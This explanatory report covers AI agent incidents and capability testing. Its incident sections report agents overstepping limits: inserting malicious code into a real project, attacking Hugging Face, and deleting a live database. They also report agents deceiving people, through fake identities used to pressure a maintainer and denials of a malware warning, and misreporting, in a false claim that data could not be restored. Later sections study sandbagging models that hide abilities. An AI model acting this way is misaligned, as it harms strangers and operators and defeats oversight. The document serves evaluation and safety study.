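In the most serious run, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. In another case, an agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. These agents used a public website much as OpenAI's agents had used the package server. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

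AISI learned of this on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. AISI had nothing designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison describes a diagram from AISI's technical paper that covers 34.5 hours of the most serious run. During that time, an outsider publicly warned that the code contained malware, and the agent posted denials. Anyone at AISI who had been following the project's page could have seen the exchange.

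AISI knew about the internet access and had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. The office manager made the same mistake when she let her assistant keep access to old spreadsheets because its previous model couldn't alter their macros. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. In a later summary, AISI (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

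The behaviour was concentrated in one model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. By the rule of three, their average rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the rate for any one of them could be higher.

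An operator can also be wrong about whether an agent has an internet connection at all. In four earlier incidents, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while taking hacking tests built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search of the records found three of these cases. That search missed a set of transcripts, so Anthropic did not find the fourth case until August, seven months after it happened. Checking for an internet connection before the tests would have revealed the error, even if nobody knew what the models could do with it.

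### Incidents in ordinary use

Apart from those in OpenAI's May training runs, these incidents happened during tests in which agents were told to hack something, often with safeguards switched off. Most operators don't ask agents to do that, but Anthropic describes three cases from its staff's everyday use of Claude Code, in which auto mode's automated check stopped the agent.

In one case, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user wanted the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, but it chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

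The failed upload is the easiest of the three to imagine in a small firm. If the office assistant can't save the salary table to shared storage, it might deliver the table by emailing it to the person who requested it, or by putting it on a free file-sharing site and sending a link. The office manager gave the assistant a connection for looking things up, and may never have considered that the assistant could also use it to publish files.

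Anthropic chose these examples to support making auto mode the default, and describes each in a sentence or two. They are evidence that such actions occur in ordinary work, but they include only actions the check blocked, not any it missed. In an exercise with Apollo Research, the check missed 7% of deliberately designed attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Those attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from its agents unprompted, so the figure isn't an error rate for normal use.

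In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. He reported on X that the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent's access was meant for building the application but extended to the live data, and only his instruction protected that data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

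The agent had deleted data that Lemkin thought was safe, and it also told him that he couldn't restore it. He tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked, so he would have been wrong to rely in an emergency on what the agent said about the system. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, but a newer model doesn't change what the agent's account is allowed to delete.

### When a route is blocked

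In several of these cases, the agent could not do its task in the expected way, so it used a tool that could do more than its operator had in mind. OpenAI found another example when it reviewed old training runs. An agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, discovered that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. The training system rewarded it for completing the task. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during part of the training of the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

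| Case | What blocked the agent | Tool and intended use | What else the tool could do | When the operator understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | Missing files, then unsolvable tasks | Package server, for downloading software | Carry messages between agents | July 20, about eight weeks after staff first saw the board |
| OpenAI training task | No way to set a post's time | Browser, for using a practice website | Act with administrator rights | In a review after the July incident |
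| AISI, July 2026 | A hard challenge, which some prompts made look impossible | Internet access, for downloading hacking tools | Contact and deceive strangers | July 28, three days after the first action |
| Anthropic staff | A failed upload | Internet access, for ordinary work | Publish an internal report | At once, because a check blocked it |

The pattern doesn't fit every case. Anthropic doesn't mention an obstacle before the mass shutdown, and in some of AISI's runs the agents had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. People also investigate agents that do something alarming, not the far larger number that meet an obstacle and then stop, ask or find a harmless alternative. The cases are therefore more useful for deciding where to look for surprises than for judging what agents usually do when they meet an obstacle.

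These incidents do suggest a quick way to look for unexpected tool use, which is to read what an agent does after a tool call fails. A harness can usually record these failures. If 1% of the 9,600 actions the office manager's assistant takes each day follow a failure, she could read those 96 in about an hour and a half. She would have a good chance of seeing the assistant switch from the shared drive to a public website. She would miss cases in which every call succeeds but the task is impossible, as when the agent on the practice website found no way to set the time.

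In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the organisations' common failure was a lack of monitoring. He considers their failures otherwise quite different, pointing out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, that Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and that AISI had done so on purpose.

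This fits AISI better than OpenAI. OpenAI did not fully monitor its research runs, but its existing monitoring raised an alert on June 27. Staff investigated and let the run continue. A second alert, on July 5, led to a thorough fix for the wrong problem. More alerts would have helped only if the people receiving them had recognised what was happening.

OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved the system after learning what to look for. A change in its procedures deals more directly with what went wrong in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, whereas in June the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run.

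### Whether the agents did what they were asked

Melanie Mitchell, a Santa Fe Institute professor who studies AI, objects to describing these agents as having gone rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Machine-learning systems have long achieved stated goals through shortcuts their designers didn't intend. In these tests, people told agents to find ways to exploit software and put them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. Mitchell worries that talk of rogue AI hides those decisions. Willison likewise found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets.

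AISI's own account supports much of this. AISI hadn't forbidden the agents to involve outsiders, and in several runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope. OpenAI's 100-fold harness effect also suggests that the operator's choices matter a great deal.

But "what they were asked" has to include the limits in the instructions. ExploitGym instructed agents to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. METR found that the agents discussed this limit at length and joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. AISI's agents had no such explicit limit, but some tried to deceive strangers despite having the instructions for an approved solution.

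According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI's agent had reasoned that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably real. This weakens the defence that the agent misunderstood the situation, although its written reasoning also called the project's maintainers "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident without internet access. The researchers took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some replays, the model continued the task with simulated tools. In others, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

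With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every replay with sixteen additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

An explicit ban cut attacks from 100% of replays to 12%, so AISI's failure to include one probably mattered. But with only 25 replays, the true rate under the ban could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% is too high for an action that could harm a stranger. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would normally put such a ban in the agent's main instructions rather than in a summary of earlier work. It might be more effective in the main instructions.

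The replays also show that an operator can learn little by asking an agent what it would do. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question, and three models showed it clearly when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. If the office manager asked her assistant whether it would ever publish the salary table, its answer might be sensible but reveal little about what it would do after a failed upload.

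A model may behave differently in a replay if it suspects that its surroundings are simulated, so the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, and they think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test of its behaviour. Mythos 5 may behave worse than most models, since Anthropic found that it seemed to be an outlier on tests of biased reasoning and of willingness to probe boundaries.

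Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues more broadly in Scientific American that similar behaviour from several developers' models, despite strong commercial reasons to prevent it, suggests that it is hard to train away. This doesn't contradict Mitchell's point about responsibility, because people chose the tasks, the tools and the missing safeguards, and they can be accountable for those choices even if an agent ignored a limit. AISI writes that the extent and severity of the behaviour went beyond what it had anticipated. If Willison is right that the result was predictable, AISI's surprise is harder to excuse, because it specialises in testing what models can do.

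### What case reports leave out about frequency

An operator's estimate of how likely such an incident is depends heavily on what she counts. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It found the same three incidents, the fourth one, and no others of similar or worse severity, which is a rate of about one in 120 million.

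None of these figures is the rate for an office assistant. AISI used hard challenges, open internet access and no cyber classifiers. In most of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system, so including them makes incidents look rarer. A useful rate would count only runs in which the agent had the relevant access and met a similar obstacle, and none of these organisations has published one.

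Even the number of incidents is debatable. AISI's 19 actions came mostly from one sustained effort by one agent. At OpenAI, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack soon after it began. An analyst could count the attack as one incident or as about 700, but the agents shared methods, passwords and assignments, so their decisions were far from independent. If the first few had found nothing at Hugging Face, most of the others would probably have kept working on other things.

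The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gathered nearly 700 cases of what it classed as scheming by AI systems from posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Claw Times, a news site, reports this as a fivefold increase in the rate of misbehaviour. But the count would also have risen fivefold if five times as many people had used agents and posted about them, with no change in how the agents behaved. Like the Reddit complaints, the posts depend on who notices a problem and chooses to report it.

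The more careful investigations also depend on someone noticing the incident. AISI's alert depended on an agent's use of Tor, and OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had made it public. An agent that reads a file it doesn't need may not prompt an alert or a complaint. Such cases could be far more common than the published ones, or very rare.

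## Experiments with models: how test conditions change the result

An incident report describes one combination of model, harness, tools and circumstances, so readers can rarely tell which of them mattered. The cause of OpenAI's 100-fold harness effect is also partly unclear. Experimenters can hold the model fixed and change one condition at a time. Their results are mainly useful to an operator whose agent has failed a test and who wants to know what she can conclude from the failure.

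### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose the office manager wants to know whether her assistant could log in to a website with a password it found in the shared storage. She sets up a practice account, saves its password in an old document and asks the assistant to log in. If it succeeds, she knows it has the ability, but a failure could have several explanations. Her instructions may have been vague, the code runner may have lacked a program for handling web pages, or the harness may have stopped the run at step fifty when the assistant needed sixty.

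A test score is a lower bound on an agent's capability, because the agent may do better under other conditions. Elicitation raises this bound by improving the conditions, for example with clearer instructions, more tools, more computing time, more attempts or further training.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to perform well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating French words, the prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. Testers can show that a model has a capability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but they can't rule the capability out, because they can't try every reasonable prompt.

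Successes need checking too, because a test can accidentally reveal its answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) mentions a report by other researchers that an official harness for the benchmark τ-bench showed the model examples that overlapped with the test. A model might also underperform deliberately, which would make a low score even weaker evidence of its ability.

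### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to raise a score is to let the agent try again. If it succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

If an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, a tester who allows one attempt will see it fail 70% of the time, but it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With a 1% chance per attempt, it would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred.

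A run of failures therefore doesn't prove that an agent can't do a task. If the assistant fails to log in twenty times, the office manager can rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 14%. But an agent with a 14% success rate would have a 78% chance of logging in at least once in its next ten attempts.

The 97% is useful only if something can recognise the success. The result of a login attempt is clear at once. But suppose the assistant produces ten lists of invoices that look fraudulent, each with a 30% chance of being right. If the office manager can't tell which are right and picks one at random, she still has a 30% chance of getting a right one. If she has a checking program that accepts 90% of right lists and 10% of wrong ones, and she takes the first list it accepts, that list is right in 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%, of cases, which is well above 30% but still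 below 97%.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found this limit in ten leading models, which often produced a right answer among several attempts but failed to identify it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the value of feedback by letting models submit up to 999 answers to each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they weren't.

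Even the 9.3 points overstate what a user would get, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any of the answers was right, and a user without an answer key wouldn't know which one to use. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, models kept their correct answers, perhaps because an agent can run a program to see whether it works.

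Persistence therefore helps most on tasks where the agent can tell whether an attempt worked. Many of these tasks should worry an operator, such as getting into an account, opening a locked file or finding a working internet connection.

The calculation also assumes that every task is equally hard. If two agents each solve 30% of a test, one may have a 30% chance on each task, while the other may always solve the same three tasks in ten and never solve the rest. Ten attempts at each task would raise the first agent's score to 97% and leave the second's at 30%. To tell them apart, a tester has to repeat each task and record its results separately.

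### One model in several harnesses

Earlier models also gained a lot from better conditions. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training, including better prompts, tools, harnesses and methods of choosing among answers. They estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gains. Most of the techniques helped as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Further training to bring out an ability typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. These estimates are based on other researchers' published results for the models of the time, but newer experiments have measured some of the effects directly.

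*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the office manager's situation. It tested ten models on 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data and reviewing expense claims, and ran each model in seven harnesses. No harness was best for every model. For nine of the models, the average score (out of 100) was 5 to 9.5 points higher in the model's best harness than in its worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another.

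GPT-5.6 Luna handled one task differently in two harnesses. A participant had replaced an earlier résumé with a revised one, but the declaration sent with the earlier résumé was still valid. In one harness, the model kept the revised résumé and the declaration. In the other, it downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. It then checked the files it had selected and found nothing wrong, because it compared them with each other and not with what the participant had sent.

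Some of the gaps are due to chance, since Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once. If all seven harnesses were equally good and chance moved each average score by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the best harness would still beat the worst by about 5 points on average. But chance is a poor explanation for the 39-point gap, or for the Nanobot harness coming last for six of the ten models.

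Small tests are much more prone to this noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* compared four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 27 percentage points (only four tasks), and the noise in a single run was about 13 points (two tasks). An office manager who tries two harnesses on a dozen of her own tasks could easily pick the worse one.

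Larger comparisons suggest the effect is real but varies in size. *OfficePrism* (2026) ran ten models in five harnesses on business tasks, using two setups, and found a median gap of 8.6 points between the best and worst harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models in three harnesses on questions for general-purpose assistants and found a 28-point gap between harnesses for a single model.

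Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their harness. Yao and colleagues found some support for this, because the average scores of better models varied less. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* predicted the same before its experiment, but the results contradicted the prediction. The 28-point gap occurred with Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models tested, on the harder questions. An operator who moves to a better model therefore can't assume that the choice of harness no longer matters.

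METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such effect when it compared these two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses on long tasks. When METR resampled the results to estimate the role of chance, Claude Code beat a very simple harness in 50.7% of the samples, which is a tie. Codex beat METR's harness in 14.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Claude Code test used Opus 4.5, the model with the 9.5-point gap on SWE-bench Pro, so the benefit of a specialised harness seems to depend on the tasks and on the harness it is compared with.

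METR also notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its tests left the agents to work alone. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, although no user was there to reply. An agent that does well with a user present may do worse unattended, so operators should test it the way they plan to use it.

Total scores can also hide changes in ability that later surprise operators. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a harness can change which tasks an agent solves without making it better or worse overall. If the office manager switches harnesses and the score stays the same, her assistant may still have lost some abilities and gained others.

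### Tools and computing time

Tools can make a larger difference than the rest of the harness, though few experiments isolate them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites a 2024 project that improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. The project gave models tools and let them reason step by step, among other changes, so the tools account for only part of the gain. A score can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5% or less, but scores that low are the ones that lead people to conclude a model lacks an ability.

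Researchers have studied computing time more systematically. They usually measure it in tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes text, and most tests stop an agent when it has used a fixed number. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
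|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are partly due to the generous budgets testers already use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that computing time matters very little for software, or a great deal.

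On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual budget is tiny, and even one hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra computing time helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak. When METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, its estimate of what the model could do also barely changed.

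Cybersecurity tasks have produced the largest gains. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the most capable models it tested, that length was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

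AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap for some purposes, though it acknowledges that the results understate what models can do. Without the cap, models succeed so often on its existing tasks that AISI can't estimate a time horizon. The fixed budget also lets it compare models. These are sensible reasons for a researcher, but an operator who reads the published figure may take it for the most the model can do.

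These gaps can remain after a model goes on sale. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported on models released in or before November 2025. They found that raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let these models solve about 8% of AISI's tasks for the first time. Standard tests would have missed these successes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a 50-million-token run at only about $10, and the highest at under $60.

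In a related study of simulated attacks, AISI notes that its operators needed no particular technical skill to benefit from a larger budget. The same is true in an office. If the office manager tests her AI assistant with a limit of fifty steps and a colleague later raises it to five hundred so that a long report can finish, her earlier results no longer apply to the agent the firm is running.

### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

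When a model's score rises after a change in test conditions, the tester learns that the old score was too low, but not how much higher the model could score. Some researchers test elicitation methods against a known answer by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when a password appeared in the prompt, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, training on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

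They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the model's coding ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the imitated model was so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several techniques for recovering hidden abilities in models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises its results and revisits one of them. Prompting and further training could both recover hidden abilities, but only training worked for code. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text), failed.

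Le and colleagues instead set a few of these activations to the values they take when the model performs well. Across eleven models, this recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as training did. The method failed on models trained with circuit-breaking, which diverts the model's internal processing.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability, and a blue team tried to identify those two. The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly without training them, and two with training. It did particularly badly with prompts, because even irrelevant ones, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing.

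| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing the instructions | Recovered some abilities in *The Elicitation Game*, but not code; unreliable for Taylor and colleagues |
| Training on correct examples of the same task | One example often enough for Greenblatt and colleagues, and always enough for Taylor and colleagues |
| Training on examples of other tasks | Worked for Taylor and colleagues when a model hid its ability on many tasks, but not when it hid it on one |
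| Rewarding the model's own correct answers | Worked for Greenblatt and colleagues if the model sometimes answered correctly to begin with |
| Adding random noise to the model | Failed on all eleven models tested by Le and colleagues |
| Setting activations to their values in good performance | Matched training for Le and colleagues, except after circuit-breaking |

Training is the most reliable technique here, but it can also teach a model something new. In one of Taylor's models, the password raised the score on a hacking test by 13 percentage points, while training on one example would have raised it by about 35, so the extra points can't all have come from the hidden ability. *Bits That Count* proposes separating the two effects by measuring how much generalisable information a model takes in during training. When the ability already exists, a few bits from a single example can release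 much of it, whereas teaching a new ability takes more. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* likewise found that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, a tiny fraction of a model's total, could recover up to half of the missing performance.

Real gaps in an operator's knowledge may be harder to close than these artificial ones, because the researchers knew the ability existed and had good examples of it. Setting activations also requires paired examples of the model performing well and badly, which someone who has never seen the ability would struggle to supply. Greenblatt and colleagues add that an ability researchers have just trained into a model may be unusually easy to bring out. When they built the restriction into small models from the start, instead of adding it later, unlocking the ability took two to four times as much data.

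Most operators can't train their models. The office manager can rewrite her instructions, but that is the least reliable of the techniques that sometimes work. If her assistant still fails a test after she has tried five wordings, she has weaker evidence that it can't do the task than a developer who trained the same model on the task and still saw it fail. She can at least find out whether her supplier trained the model on the task and tested it again.

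### How much elicitation is enough

Shah and colleagues point out that testers can always find another way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear point at which to stop improving the test conditions. They call the right amount of effort an open question.

The most common answer is to match the effort of a realistic user. Shah and colleagues are concerned with misuse, so their user is a motivated criminal, and they define elicitation as finding the score that such a person could probably reach. They also consider requiring the developer to put in more effort than any criminal would, but think the added safety probably doesn't justify the extra effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that ties elicitation to the resources of the people the company is worried about, and criticises it for not specifying those resources.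 Without that detail, a company can describe almost any amount of testing as sufficient.

A realistic user is easier to describe for an office assistant than for a model sold to the public, because the office manager knows the harness, the tools and the step limit. But she has to count strangers as users, since anyone can write to the mailbox. Someone who wants the assistant to send him a password can word the request a hundred different ways, so even a 1% success rate would be worrying.

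Testers can also keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model solves harder tasks as its budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues treat the curve of score against tokens as nearly flat when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a tester may run out of money before the curve flattens. A curve may also flatten because of the harness, for example if it loses track of long tasks, and the score might rise again in a better harness.

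Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a short run costs $1 and succeeds 2% of the time, a longer one costs $4 and succeeds 20% of the time, and a very long one costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time. The costs per success are $50, $20 and about $33, so the middle budget is the best value. This is a sensible way to choose a budget for useful work, but a worse way to look for dangerous abilities, because the longest runs succeed more often and someone may be willing to pay for them.

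None of these rules guarantees that a tester has found a model's full capability, so developers also add a safety margin. They can act when a model comes close to a worrying score. Shah and colleagues describe margins that developers set in months or computing power, to leave time to prepare safeguards before the next test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, recommends cautious thresholds and independent review of the elicitation records and transcripts.

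Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. When AISI raised the token budget twentyfold, its estimate of the length of tasks the best models could reliably do rose about sevenfold, and newer models gained more than older ones. A margin based on last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

An operator can add a safety margin by making the test easier than the real situation. If the assistant normally has fifty steps, the office manager can allow two hundred and tell it which document contains the practice password. If it still fails, that is much better evidence that it can't log in than a failure under ordinary conditions. If it succeeds only with the hint, she should still treat it as able to log in, because a supplier's email could mention the same document.

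## Tests that search for capabilities and predict behaviour

The office manager tested whether her assistant could log in to a website because she had thought of the possibility, but many capability surprises involve abilities nobody thought to test. A test can help with those only if it gives information about tasks it doesn't include or finds new tasks by itself.

### Task length

METR's time horizon summarises an agent's results as the length of task it can finish. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

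To measure it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. It then runs the agent six times on each task, with tools and a limit on tokens and time, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

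Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the S-shaped curve from standard test theory, with task length as the difficulty.

Suppose the office assistant completes 90% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 50% of those that take two hours, and 10% of those that take sixteen hours. Its 50% horizon is two hours. On the same curve, its 80% horizon is about 32 minutes, and its 99% horizon is about a minute and a half. An operator who wants to let an agent work unsupervised may care most about the 99% figure, but METR doesn't publish one. Estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

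A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and seventeen minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help only with that last group.

The shape of the curve is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of office work, the office manager may gain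 little by giving her assistant 3-minute jobs instead of 30-minute ones.

### Whether the tasks are still hard enough

To locate the 50% point, testers need some tasks that the agent usually completes and others that it usually fails. If it completes nearly all of them, the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest task.

METR has had this problem throughout 2026. In January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from roughly 2–21 hours to 3–12 hours. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

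The next month, METR (2026) already called the larger task set nearly saturated in a progress report. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, and Understanding AI reported that the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. From May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

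On November 20, METR published a new version, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

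The new tasks won't stay hard for long at that rate. If the horizon is 40 hours, it would reach 160 hours after two doublings, or about seven months. Timing three people on a 160-hour task would take twelve weeks of paid work. METR will probably have to keep estimating how long its hardest tasks take people, which makes the horizons less certain.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much this matters by allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people differ from each other, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. An operator can therefore use the trend to judge how quickly her findings will go out of date, but she should put less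 weight on the figure for any one model.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and in the versions before November a program could score the result. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knows the project would be faster. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole and not only by an automatic check.

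Tests on real work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. He estimates that the benchmark horizon at an 80% success rate is 33 times the internal horizon for the same model at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

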